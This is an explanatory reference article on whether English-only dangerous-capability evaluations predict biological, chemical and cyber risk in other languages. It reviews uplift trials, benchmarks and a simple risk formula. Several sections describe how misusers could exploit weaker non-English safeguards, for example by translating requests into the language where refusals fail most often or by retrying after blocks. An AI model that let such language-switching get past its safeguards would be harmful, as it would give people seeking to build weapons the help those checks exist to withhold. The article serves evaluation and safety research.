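# Do English-only dangerous-capability evaluations predict risk in other languages?

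## What do English-only dangerous-capability evaluations measure?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could substantially help a person cause severe harm, such as by building a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Most of these models are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text and can answer in dozens of languages. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these tests before they release a model and use the results to help decide how much protection it needs.

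Most testing happens in English. This is especially true of tests for advanced cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A developer that relies on an English result is therefore inferring the risk in every other language the model will answer in. How reliable that inference is depends partly on what the tests measure.

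### Four kinds of test

The cheapest kind of evaluation is a question set, a fixed list of questions, often multiple-choice, that a computer grades. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight developers' reports and found that question sets made up around 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The sets vary considerably in difficulty. Ho and Berg think the biology and chemistry parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, 1,681 questions in all, often resemble a science quiz. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, asks how to troubleshoot laboratory work, and expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities.

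By mid-2025, models had outscored the human experts on most published question sets, but it is unclear what this implies. Ho and Berg regard a low score as good evidence that a model adds little risk, but they consider a high score ambiguous because a question set leaves out much of what makes the real task hard.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model, as an attacker would. They can find failures that a fixed list of prompts would miss. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that these exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that testers rarely check what the same person could have achieved with a search engine.

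In an agent task, the model is given tools and a goal and must work through many steps without help, for instance by running software or moving through a simulated computer network. RAND, an American research institute, supports using such tasks in biology as well as in cyber security because computational tools for biological research generally require specialised expertise, and an agent that can operate them might save a novice from having to acquire it.

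None of these methods directly measures uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. To measure it, researchers run a human uplift trial, in which they randomly assign participants to work with or without the model and compare the two groups. Vaccaro and colleagues express the result as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is people's performance with the model and H is their performance without it. A ratio of 1 means that the model adds nothing. If people can't do the task at all without the model, H is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has created a new capability. They also want the model to attempt the task alone, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether participants contributed anything or only passed on its answer.

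### Two early trials

Two studies published in January 2024 show how researchers put this into practice, and the debate about language started from them.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran a study for RAND that combined elements of red-teaming and an uplift trial. Fifteen teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to plan a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Some teams could use only the internet, and others could also use one of two language models. Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two, so a plan that was strong on one and very weak on the other scored low.

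The researchers found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without help from a model. They also thought that differences in the teams' skill and approach probably affected the results much more than access to a model did, which is a serious limitation in a study of only fifteen teams. Walsh (2024) quotes them as concluding that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, but the study is too small to support such a broad claim.

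OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published at the end of the same month, describes a trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students with at least one university course in biology each worked alone. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' mean score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although it noted that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed total accuracy alone. A trial of this size can detect only very large effects. OpenAI pointed out that missing a real danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm, and Vaccaro and colleagues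 accordingly ask for trials large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety.

Both studies tested models from 2023, so their results are out of date. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also published by RAND, argued that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

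### Capability, safeguards and thresholds

Safeguards, meaning anything that stops a model from giving harmful help, can create a large gap between what a model is able to do and what the released product will do for a user. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, distinguishes work on the model from measures around its use. Developers can filter the text a model learns from, or train it further afterwards, for example to refuse certain requests. Once the model is in use, they can also monitor what people do with it and restrict who has access. Many add a classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful.

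To measure capability apart from safeguards, developers often test a "helpful-only" model, which has had no refusal training. Testing safeguards requires the deployed product, with its refusals and filters in place. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the biologists used a research version of GPT-4 that answered without refusing, while the students used the standard version. A simple text search found refusals or technical errors in roughly 10 per cent of the students' conversations and 1 per cent of the biologists', and OpenAI observed that the students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the model's restrictions. The students' gain of 0.25 therefore reflects both GPT-4's capability and its safeguards, and the trial provides no way to separate their effects.

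In other languages, as in English, a useless answer from a released product may mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that a safeguard blocked a useful answer. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the product separately for this kind of reason.

Developers use the results in release decisions by comparing them with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which their own policies call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic, for example, set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use CBRN weapons. It applied the corresponding protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but did not say that it had. Ho and Berg found no strong evidence in the published tests that models enabled amateurs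 to build biological weapons, but they thought Anthropic was largely right to take the precaution because the tests could not rule out this possibility either.

The link between a score and a threshold of concern is loose. In one trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the level of concern at a fivefold uplift over an internet baseline of 25 per cent. Ho and Berg observe that this would seem to require a score of 125 per cent, and Anthropic did not publish the range of the scale. OpenAI had provisionally treated an accuracy of 8 out of 10 as worrying, while conceding that nobody yet knew how much additional access to information would be dangerous. A threshold based on uplift also depends on the baseline, which varies with who the user is.

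### How language came into the debate

A 2024 essay in Time criticised the near-complete absence of non-English testing in the early bioweapon studies, citing the OpenAI and RAND trials as examples. The criticism was fair. In the RAND trial, Mouton and colleagues restricted every team, including the baseline teams, to English-language sources. OpenAI's account does not discuss language, and its participants were all US citizens or permanent residents. The essay was less careful about the findings, which it summarised as showing that models were no better than search engines. OpenAI had reported a small gain that it could not confirm.

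The essay's argument was about what people can do without the model. Someone who speaks little English and wants technical information has to search in their own language, where they may find little, or translate back and forth and lose meaning. A model that answers directly in their language removes that barrier. The essay added that most Western efforts against violent non-state groups concentrate on regions where few people speak English as a first language. It expressly did not claim that a model gives more dangerous answers in Pashto, Arabic or Russian.

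A model can give more uplift in a language it handles less well. In an invented example, an English speaker scores 5 out of 10 on a task with a search engine and 6 with a model, an uplift ratio of 1.2. The model is noticeably worse in Pashto, but a Pashto speaker scores 2 with a search engine and 4 with the model, a ratio of 2. An English-only trial would report only the smaller gain. Whether the Pashto speaker is the greater worry depends on whether a score of 4 is enough to do harm, which the ratio does not measure.

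The essay went further, concluding that AI makes such groups as capable as if they spoke fluent English. This assumes that AI's answers are equally good in every language, which the essay did not test, and it did not establish how much the groups would gain. It may also have underestimated what they could already do, since a determined group could use ordinary translation software or recruit someone who reads English. Agrawal, Kapoor and colleagues argue that a confident answer about biological risk requires a robust way of testing and a sound threat model, meaning an account of how AI could increase the danger. The essay still identified a real omission, because a threat model is incomplete if it assumes that every attacker works in English.

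How well a model answers in a language depends largely on how much text in that language it was trained on. English is the clearest case of a high-resource language, with roughly half of all web content (Fortune, 2025). A low-resource language has little digital text available for training, however many people speak it. Telugu, an Indian language, is low-resource despite having nearly 100 million speakers. *Polyglot machines*, an Economist article from January 2024, reported that English made up 47 per cent of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text that developers use for training, while Telugu's share was too small to register. At the time, GPT-4 scored 85 per cent on a common question-and-answer test in English and 62 per cent in Telugu. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so these figures illustrate how training data affects performance rather than the size of the gap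 today.

### What "predict" could mean

A gap of that sort does not by itself make English results useless for other languages. It depends on what they have to predict. Let E be a model's score in English, L its score on the same test in another language, and T the threshold. There are at least four possible meanings:

- Same score: L = E, apart from sampling error.
- Same side of the threshold: L is at or above T exactly when E is.
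- Upper bound: the risk in every other language is no greater than the risk in English. Risk here means the danger from the released product, and so takes in the safeguards and the user's baseline as well as the score.
- Same ordering: if model A outscores model B in English, it also does so in the other language.

English results can easily predict one of these but not another. With a threshold of 50, a model that scores 80 in English and 60 in Telugu is above the threshold in both languages despite a gap of 20 points. A model that scores 49 in English and 51 in Telugu is on opposite sides of the threshold, although the gap is only 2 points. Two models might score 45 and 40 in English but 60 and 55 in another language. Their order is the same in both languages, but both are below the threshold in English and above it in the other language.

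If the English score is below the threshold, a developer that wants to forgo the stronger safeguards needs to know that the model is also below the threshold in every other language. This is one half of the same-side condition, and it does not require equal scores. The other half, that a model above the threshold in English is also above it in Telugu, does not affect the decision, because the developer already needs stronger safeguards based on the English result. When the English score is above the threshold, the developer needs to know whether safeguards that work in English fail more often in other languages. In both cases it needs an upper bound across languages, at least if it offers one product to speakers of every language. A mistaken inference does the most harm when the English score is low, because developers draw the most reassurance from that result.

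Ordering models is useful for other purposes, such as choosing between them or arguing that a new model is no more dangerous than one already on the market. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a similar use, estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores with a regression fitted to earlier human trials. If all the participants in those trials worked in English, the regression would provide little evidence about the size of the uplift for people working in other languages.

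A model's capability in English is a plausible upper bound on its capability in other languages, because models learn from more text in English than in any other language. Risk also depends on the safeguards and the baseline, and having more English text is no reason to expect either to be worst in English.

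## How do weaker capability and weaker safeguards combine into risk?

A model that is less capable in a language gives its users less help in that language. If its safeguards are also weaker there, more of that help reaches people who mean harm. Whether the risk is higher or lower than in English depends on which effect is larger. This reference illustrates the trade-off with its own simple formula and hypothetical numbers.

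### A formula for expected uplift

Let b be the user's baseline, here the chance that they complete some harmful task without the model. Let c be their chance of completing it with the model's help, and r the chance that safeguards block that help. A user who runs into a block falls back on the baseline, so their overall chance of success is rb + (1 − r)c. Subtracting b leaves the expected uplift:

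U = (1 − r)(c − b)

The first bracket is the chance that the help gets through, and the second is the value of that help. U is a difference here, which counts the extra successes directly. Vaccaro and colleagues and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) use a ratio instead, which treats a rise from 1 to 2 per cent as equal to a rise from 40 to 80 per cent, although the second adds forty times as many successes.

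Suppose that in English c = 0.80, b = 0.50 and r = 0.95. The model's help adds 0.30 and gets past the safeguards one time in twenty, so U = 0.015. In language X the baseline is the same, but the model is weaker (c = 0.70) and so are its safeguards (r = 0.85). The help adds only 0.20 but gets past the safeguards three times as often, so U = 0.030. The risk is twice as high as in English, although the help adds a third less.

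Language X is riskier than English when (1 − r) × 0.20 exceeds 0.015, which means when r is below 0.925, a small drop from 0.95. Help in English is worth one and a half times as much as help in X, so X becomes riskier once its safeguards fail more than one and a half times as often as the English ones, which here means more than 7.5 per cent of the time instead of 5. This margin narrows as the English safeguards improve. If r is 0.99 in English, the break-even point in X is 0.985, and a tester would need several thousand prompts in each language to detect that difference of half a percentage point reliably.

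Without safeguards (r = 0 in both languages), the order reverses, and the values are 0.30 for English and 0.20 for X. A helpful-only test and a test of the released product can therefore correctly rank the two languages in opposite orders.

### The baseline as a third effect

As in the earlier Pashto example, a lower baseline can make a weaker model's help worth more. If poorer search results in X reduce b from 0.50 to 0.35, the model's help is worth 0.35, compared with 0.30 in English.

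| | c | b | Value of help (c − b) | r | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.015 |
| Language X | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.030 |
| Language X, poorer search | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.0525 |

With the lower baseline, equally strong safeguards would leave the uplift in X above the English level. At r = 0.95 the uplift would be 0.0175, and the safeguards would have to block about 95.7 per cent of help to reduce it to the English level.

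An Amazon-led trial shows how much can depend on b. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write attack plans with either a pre-release model or an ordinary search engine. Specialists rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19 to 69 per cent of cases, depending on the domain, and all four CBRN domains passed the study's 10 per cent mark. But the researchers confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. They counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revisions of existing plans. The example's 0.15 fall in the baseline would exceed that tenth on its own.

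### When an English result is an upper bound

Measuring r in every language would be a huge task. A developer could avoid it if a single English test gave a ceiling for all of them, and the natural candidate is the helpful-only result. With no safeguards, r = 0 and the uplift is simply c − b. Adding safeguards can only lower that figure, provided the model's help is worth something in the first place. An English helpful-only result is therefore an upper bound on uplift in every other language if two conditions hold:

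- Capability is no higher in any other language, so c is at most its English value.
- The baseline is no lower, so b is at least its English value.

Together these conditions are stricter than necessary. The bound still holds with a lower baseline if capability falls by at least as much. In the table, capability falls by 0.10 and the baseline by 0.15, so the bound fails. If a developer's threshold is an absolute score, the baseline is irrelevant and only the first condition matters.

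Even where the bound holds, it is loose. In the example it is 0.30, twenty times the expected uplift from the released product in English. It is therefore most useful for a weak model. If the helpful-only result is already below the threshold, the developer doesn't need to know how well the safeguards hold in Telugu. For a strong model, the bound is above the threshold and doesn't show whether the actual risk is too, so the developer has to test the safeguards in each language.

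### Can capability be higher in another language?

The first condition probably holds for general knowledge. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (*The Masked Advantage*, 2026) gave roughly 80 models multiple-choice questions in English and 13 other languages, and used a statistical method that separates question difficulty from model ability. On questions that needed no local knowledge, the models did better in English than in each of the other languages. The average gap was 0.79 on a log-odds scale, which means that a model with a 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly in English would have about a 31 per cent chance in the other language. The gap was smaller for Chinese and French.

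On average, models answered questions about local culture in China and France better in Chinese and French, but for most other languages they did better in English. Zhang and colleagues then subtracted the general gap to test whether the local language gave better access to local knowledge once fluency was set aside. It did in 98 per cent of the combinations of model and language. They interpret this to mean that weak fluency masks the advantage. Even without this adjustment, four proprietary models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) answered most of the local questions better in the local language. If they are right about fluency, the first condition becomes less safe as models become more fluent.

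Two earlier benchmarks are consistent with this. In *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025), translating questions into English generally helped models answer general-knowledge questions, but they tended to do better on language-specific questions in the original language. *MultiLoKo* (2025), which covers 31 languages, reports a similar result for local knowledge, except in Hindi. It attributes the result to models' limited ability to transfer what they learned in one language to another.

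This evidence is about culture, not weapons. Technical knowledge would break the condition in the same way if a specialised literature existed mainly in, say, Russian or Japanese and a model had learned from it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that English-only tests may understate what a model can do with knowledge available mainly in other languages, but its brief offers no measured case from biology, chemistry or cyber security. Such cases are probably rarer in these fields than in local history, because so much science is published in English. They would also be easy to miss. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MSQA*, point out that a benchmark translated from English mostly tests whether a model can handle English-origin knowledge in another language. A developer that translated its English question set could find a drop in capability, but would have little chance of finding knowledge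 that the English set never covered.

Comprehension is separate from knowledge, and models don't always comprehend English best either. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, gave three older models short scenarios followed by simple questions in 12 languages. GPT-4o answered 94 per cent correctly in Spanish and 82 per cent in English, while DeepSeek-V3 answered 93 per cent correctly in Italian and 75 per cent in English. Grok-3's scores in its five best languages, including English, did not differ significantly. The task required almost no specialist knowledge, so these results don't show that any of the models would be more dangerous in Spanish, but they are evidence against assuming that performance simply follows the amount of training text.

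*CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that can search the web on 200 research tasks in which some of the necessary people or places had usable names only in languages other than English and Chinese. Each model received every task in English, in Chinese and in a third language connected with the evidence. No single prompt language was best for every model, and for one model the choice made a difference of 11.5 percentage points. The tasks were deliberately difficult for an English-only search, so the results don't measure how often such difficulty arises in ordinary research.

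The same study gives some support to English testing. Only 5.8 per cent of the classifiable errors came from an agent staying in the language of the prompt or reverting to English. Far more often, the agent switched languages but chose the wrong one or stopped too early. A search agent prompted in English can therefore draw on foreign-language sources, which an English multiple-choice question does not allow.

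### Can the baseline be lower?

The second condition is doubtful, at least for people who read only their own language. *Bridging Language Gaps* (2025), a survey of cross-language search methods, reports that Spanish, the most common language on the web after English, accounts for only 6.0 per cent of websites. It also reports that Google's cross-language search performs worse than search within one language.

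However, poorer search does not necessarily increase uplift, because it can also limit the model. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026), an AI agent searched for evidence in documents that the researchers had translated into other languages. It found 28.48 per cent of the relevant evidence in high-resource languages and 18.00 per cent in low-resource ones, and it had more trouble finding documents than using them. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI products answering mental-health questions, found an average of 12.3 cited sources for English queries and 9.2 for queries in other languages. ChatGPT's average fell from 17.5 in English to 4.3 in Twi, a Ghanaian language, while Perplexity's stayed between 8.6 and 10.2 across languages. Citation counts are a crude measure of quality, but the contrast suggests that the product can matter as much as the language.

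If the model answers from what it learned in training, poor search lowers b but barely affects c, so the uplift grows. If the model depends on the same search results as the user, b and c both fall, and the uplift may hardly change. A test in another language therefore needs to record whether the model had web access.

The baseline also depends on the person, not only on the language. *XRAG* (2025) examined real questions that people in Germany, Spain and Japan had asked language models. English and native-language search results together were enough to answer more of these questions than results in either language alone. Someone who reads both languages may therefore have a higher baseline than an English speaker who reads only English, which would satisfy the second condition. That condition is most likely to fail for the kind of person at issue in the 2024 Time essay, who reads little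 English. How much lower the baseline is for such a person on a dangerous task is an open question. The Frontier Model Forum lists search baselines in the target language among the things evaluators still need to build.

### The worst language and the average language

Ordinary users write in the language they normally use, so a developer can estimate the effect on them by averaging U across languages, weighted by how many people use each one. If 98 per cent of users write in English and 2 per cent in X, the first two rows of the table give an average of 0.0153, barely above the English figure.

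That average understates the risk from a determined misuser, who can look for the language in which the safeguards are weakest and use translation software to write in it. Vaccaro and colleagues also distinguish the worst case for determined bad actors from average gains for typical users. For a determined misuser, the relevant figure is the highest U in any language the person can use, which is 0.030 in this example, however few people normally speak X. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum recommends testing for deliberate circumvention in a broader range of languages than ordinary use would justify.

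A misuser who speaks English can write in X to get weaker safeguards, but their baseline still includes English search results. The uplift of 0.0525 in the last row of the table therefore applies only to someone limited to X.

Knowing several languages can also increase the risk. If a person could combine English-level help with the weaker safeguards of X, c would be 0.80, r would be 0.85 and U would be 0.045. With a baseline of 0.50, that is higher than the figure for either language, so testing each language separately and taking the worst result could still understate the risk. The English helpful-only bound of 0.30 would hold, because this person's capability and baseline are the same as an English speaker's.

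### What the formula leaves out

Misusers can try more than once. If each attempt were independent, the chance of getting past the safeguards at least once in n attempts would be 1 − rⁿ. In the example, the uplift after ten attempts would be about 0.12 in English and 0.16 in X. After twenty, it would be slightly higher in English, and with unlimited attempts it would approach the values without safeguards, 0.30 in English and 0.20 in X. Weak safeguards in X therefore matter most when people give up or the developer bans them after only a few attempts. In practice, attempts aren't independent, because a method that works once may keep working and a request that fails may keep failing.

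Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, handle persistence differently. In their model, safeguards cost the misuser time instead of blocking a fixed share of requests. Testers record how long it takes them to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, with extra time added for account bans, and the researchers combine this with estimates of how long a novice would be willing to spend. The resulting risk is

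R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D the damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance of success after time t, and f(t) the distribution of the time people invest. Uplift is the value of R with the safeguarded assistant minus its value with no assistant. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but it includes several things that the simpler formula omits. Two languages with the same refusal rate would carry different risks if getting past the safeguards took an afternoon in one and several months in the other.

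The number of malicious users can outweigh the other factors. If ten times as many people attempted the task in English as in X, English would have five times as many expected extra successes, despite the lower uplift per person. The number of attempts may also depend on AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the volume of AI-enabled cyberattacks separately from their success rate because it assumes that AI draws less skilled people towards difficult attacks. Most of these attacks fail, but they still add to the total harm. A model that became useful in a new language could have a similar effect among speakers of that language.

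Physical obstacles reduce the figures further, particularly for biological and chemical weapons. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors gain mostly information and help with troubleshooting but remain limited by their expertise and the practical work, whereas organised groups can pool skills and equipment. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user. Because physical obstacles vary from place to place, they can reduce U by different proportions in different languages and so change the ranking. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a country with few controls on access to biological materials, where an answer that would pose little risk elsewhere could be of real help to an attacker.

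## Does biological and chemical capability measured in English carry over?

Researchers have measured how well models answer general questions in dozens of languages, and how much models help novices with biology in English, but they have seldom measured the two together. Exceptions include a paired English and Korean test with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosives (CBRNE) questions, and tests of Apertus 1.5, a Swiss open model, in five languages. For most languages, anyone making a claim about biological or chemical capability has to combine general knowledge scores with the results of English tests and trials.

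### General knowledge in other languages

Most general comparisons use versions of MMLU, an English multiple-choice test on 57 academic subjects. OpenAI's MMMLU translates it into 14 languages, and Global-MMLU (GMMLU) covers 42. MILU takes its questions largely from Indian examinations, so it tests regional knowledge as well as command of Indian languages.

Strong models now score above 90 per cent on such tests. A reader on Hacker News summarised Anthropic's system card for the June 2026 models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, listing scores of 93.2 per cent on GMMLU, 92.9 per cent on MILU and 90.5 per cent on INCLUDE, another set of regional exam questions. These figures are second-hand, and Anthropic has since released other models, including Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up*.

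A more serious limitation is that the summary gives no English score and no breakdown by language. An average of 93 per cent over 14 languages could mean 94 per cent in thirteen of them and 80 per cent in the last. If the model scored 95 per cent in English, that score would closely predict its performance in thirteen languages but overestimate it by 15 percentage points in the other.

High scores also make differences in ability look smaller. The average gap in *The Masked Advantage* lowers a score of 50 per cent in English to 31 per cent, dividing the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. The same gap in ability would lower a score of 95 per cent to 90 and a score of 99 per cent to 98, so the visible difference shrinks from 19 points to about 1. A small gap on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that the model would lose little on a hard one. The paper's average includes many weaker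 models, and the gap may well be smaller for the best ones.

These tests are also a weak measure of biology in particular. MMLU includes law, history and philosophy, and only a handful of its subjects concern biology or chemistry. A model could have the same average score in Swahili as in English and still do worse in virology.

### How knowledge passes between languages

A language model shares facts across languages rather than storing them separately for each one, so a fact from an English textbook can help it answer a question in Spanish. The model learns by predicting text, which it can do more efficiently if it represents an idea similarly across languages. Sentences with the same meaning in English and Spanish therefore tend to produce similar activity inside the model. This overlap is usually greater for languages with plenty of training text, because the model has had more chances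 to connect their words with ideas it already represents.

Transfer can fail when the model interprets a question, retrieves the relevant knowledge or puts the answer into words. Models process text in short fragments called tokens, and a technical word in a low-resource language may split into many tokens that the model has rarely seen together, so it may misinterpret the question. Retrieval can fail if the model learned a fact under one name and the question uses another, as often happens with people and places whose names change between scripts. A model may also retrieve the right answer but express it badly, using a vague everyday word where someone in a laboratory would need a precise one.

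A multiple-choice test largely misses this last kind of failure, because the model only has to pick a letter. The model can score well in a language even if it writes poor explanations in that language.

Retrieval is probably a smaller problem for hazardous biology and chemistry, because researchers everywhere use many of the same names. Some recent models can also write out their reasoning in English before they answer, whatever the language of the question. When they do, most of the loss comes from interpreting the request and wording the reply.

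### What the English question sets measure

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark contains 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ho and Berg think its style may be quiz-like because it was originally meant to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous information. It was not optimised to measure practical laboratory knowledge.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes closer to practical work. Its questions often include images and are meant to have answers that nobody can simply look up online. Ho and Berg consider it substantially more informative about real risk than WMDP. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 still includes it among the company's evaluations for chemical and biological risk.

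*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of test matters by comparing three Amazon models on both tests and on two others. ProtocolQA asks models to correct an error in a laboratory procedure. BioLP-Bench requires long answers about real protocols, which a judge model (a language model used as a grader) scores.

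| Test (score from 0 to 1) | Nova 1.0 Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| WMDP chemistry | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| ProtocolQA | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| BioLP-Bench | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| VCT | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Nova 1.0 Pro and Nova 2.0 Lite have the same score on WMDP biology, but the newer model scores almost twice as high on VCT and more than twice as high on BioLP-Bench. Part of the difference may be because Amazon reported Nova 2.0 Lite's best score across three reasoning settings. Even so, a developer that relied on WMDP alone would conclude that the two models were equally capable in biology. It could make the same mistake when comparing one model in two languages, since a model could have equal WMDP scores in English and Hindi but be much worse at troubleshooting in one of them.

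The size of a gap between languages also depends on how a test is scored. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used VCT in a format that requires a model to identify every correct statement in a list of four to ten. Suppose a question has six statements and the model judges each one independently. If it is right about each statement 95 per cent of the time, it gets the whole question right 74 per cent of the time. If its accuracy per statement falls to 90 per cent in another language, it gets only 53 per cent of questions right. The study also counted how many changes separated each answer from the correct one, and a measure like this would show whether a model's answers in another language were slightly or badly wrong.

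Chance also complicates the comparison between languages, particularly for chemistry. Suppose a developer translated the 408 WMDP chemistry questions and the model's result changed, from right to wrong or the reverse, on 41 of them. The new wrong answers would have to outnumber the new right ones by about 13, a drop in accuracy of roughly 3 percentage points, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

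Amazon reports a single score for each model on its biology and chemistry tests and does not name the language used, so its results do not allow a comparison between languages. Translating WMDP would be fairly simple. A test like VCT, written in Chinese, Russian or Portuguese by virologists drawing on their own laboratory experience, would be more informative, but none appears to be public.

### A trial with novices at a computer

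Zhang, Knight and colleagues also tested how much models help people. They recruited 57 participants with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them questions and tasks from eight benchmarks. Ten participants, most of them with backgrounds in subjects such as literature, film or psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without language models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them completed one long task in a single condition. The time limits ranged from an hour and a half to 13 hours. Participants could search the internet in both conditions, and those working with language models had access to models including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from midway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

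The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without, but the confidence interval for that figure, from 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. The odds of success were about four times as high with models. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5 per cent without models and just over 17 per cent with them, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The effect is large by either measure. On VCT, participants scored 0.277 with models and 0.051 without, compared with 0.222 for experts who had internet access but no models. On a test of molecular biology, however, experts still did better than novices with models.

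The models usually scored higher on their own than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 0.492 and the novices 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biological research, the models scored 0.605 and the novices 0.422. Novices therefore got only part of the benefit the models could provide, and the study found that those who deferred more to the models' answers tended to do better.

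Contrary to the general pattern, novices with models scored lower on the longest virology task (0.534) than those without (0.582), though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had given all participants the scientific paper behind the task, and they think this made it a test of reading rather than of literature search. An error in the instructions and some refusals by the models also make the result harder to interpret. If the researchers are right, the result may not carry over to other languages, because someone who can't read English gains much less from having the paper, and a model that explains it in their own language might still help substantially.

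The study's description of its participants and procedure does not specify a language, but the questions were almost certainly in English. LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, two of the eight benchmarks, are English-language tests, and several participants had degrees in English or communications. The study also did not measure capability alone, because participants used models with safeguards, although 89.6 per cent of participants gave no indication in their written comments that they had difficulty getting around the safeguards.

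### A trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports much less dramatic results from a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with language models as well. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and were given objectives and equipment but no protocols. The group with language models could use those from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

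The main outcome was completion of the three tasks at the core of the process. Four of the 77 people in the model group (5.2 per cent) completed them, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent), who worked without models. Chance could easily produce this difference, but so few people finished that the result can't rule out a substantial effect. Before the trial, the researchers expected 40.4 per cent of the model group and 18.8 per cent of the internet group to succeed. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

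Other outcomes suggest modest help. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success narrowly missed statistical significance in the full sample, but it was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions. When Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

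The trial required participants to have "sufficient English proficiency to follow written technical and safety protocols". Its subgroup analyses included nonverbal reasoning and previous experience of biology and language models, but not language. It therefore provides no evidence about whether participants less comfortable in English would have gained more or less from a model. Gupta and colleagues defined the non-experts in their Amazon-led study entirely by education and experience, including American high school Advanced Placement classes. Someone who had the required education but read little English would count as the same kind of non-expert, although their search results and the model's help might both be quite different.

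Extending a laboratory trial to a second language would be expensive. Suppose a model doubled completion from 6 to 12 per cent in English but had no effect in another language. Researchers would need about 2,400 people, roughly 600 in each of four groups, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. This is a strong practical reason to rely on cheaper tests, but the contrast between these two trials makes that risky.

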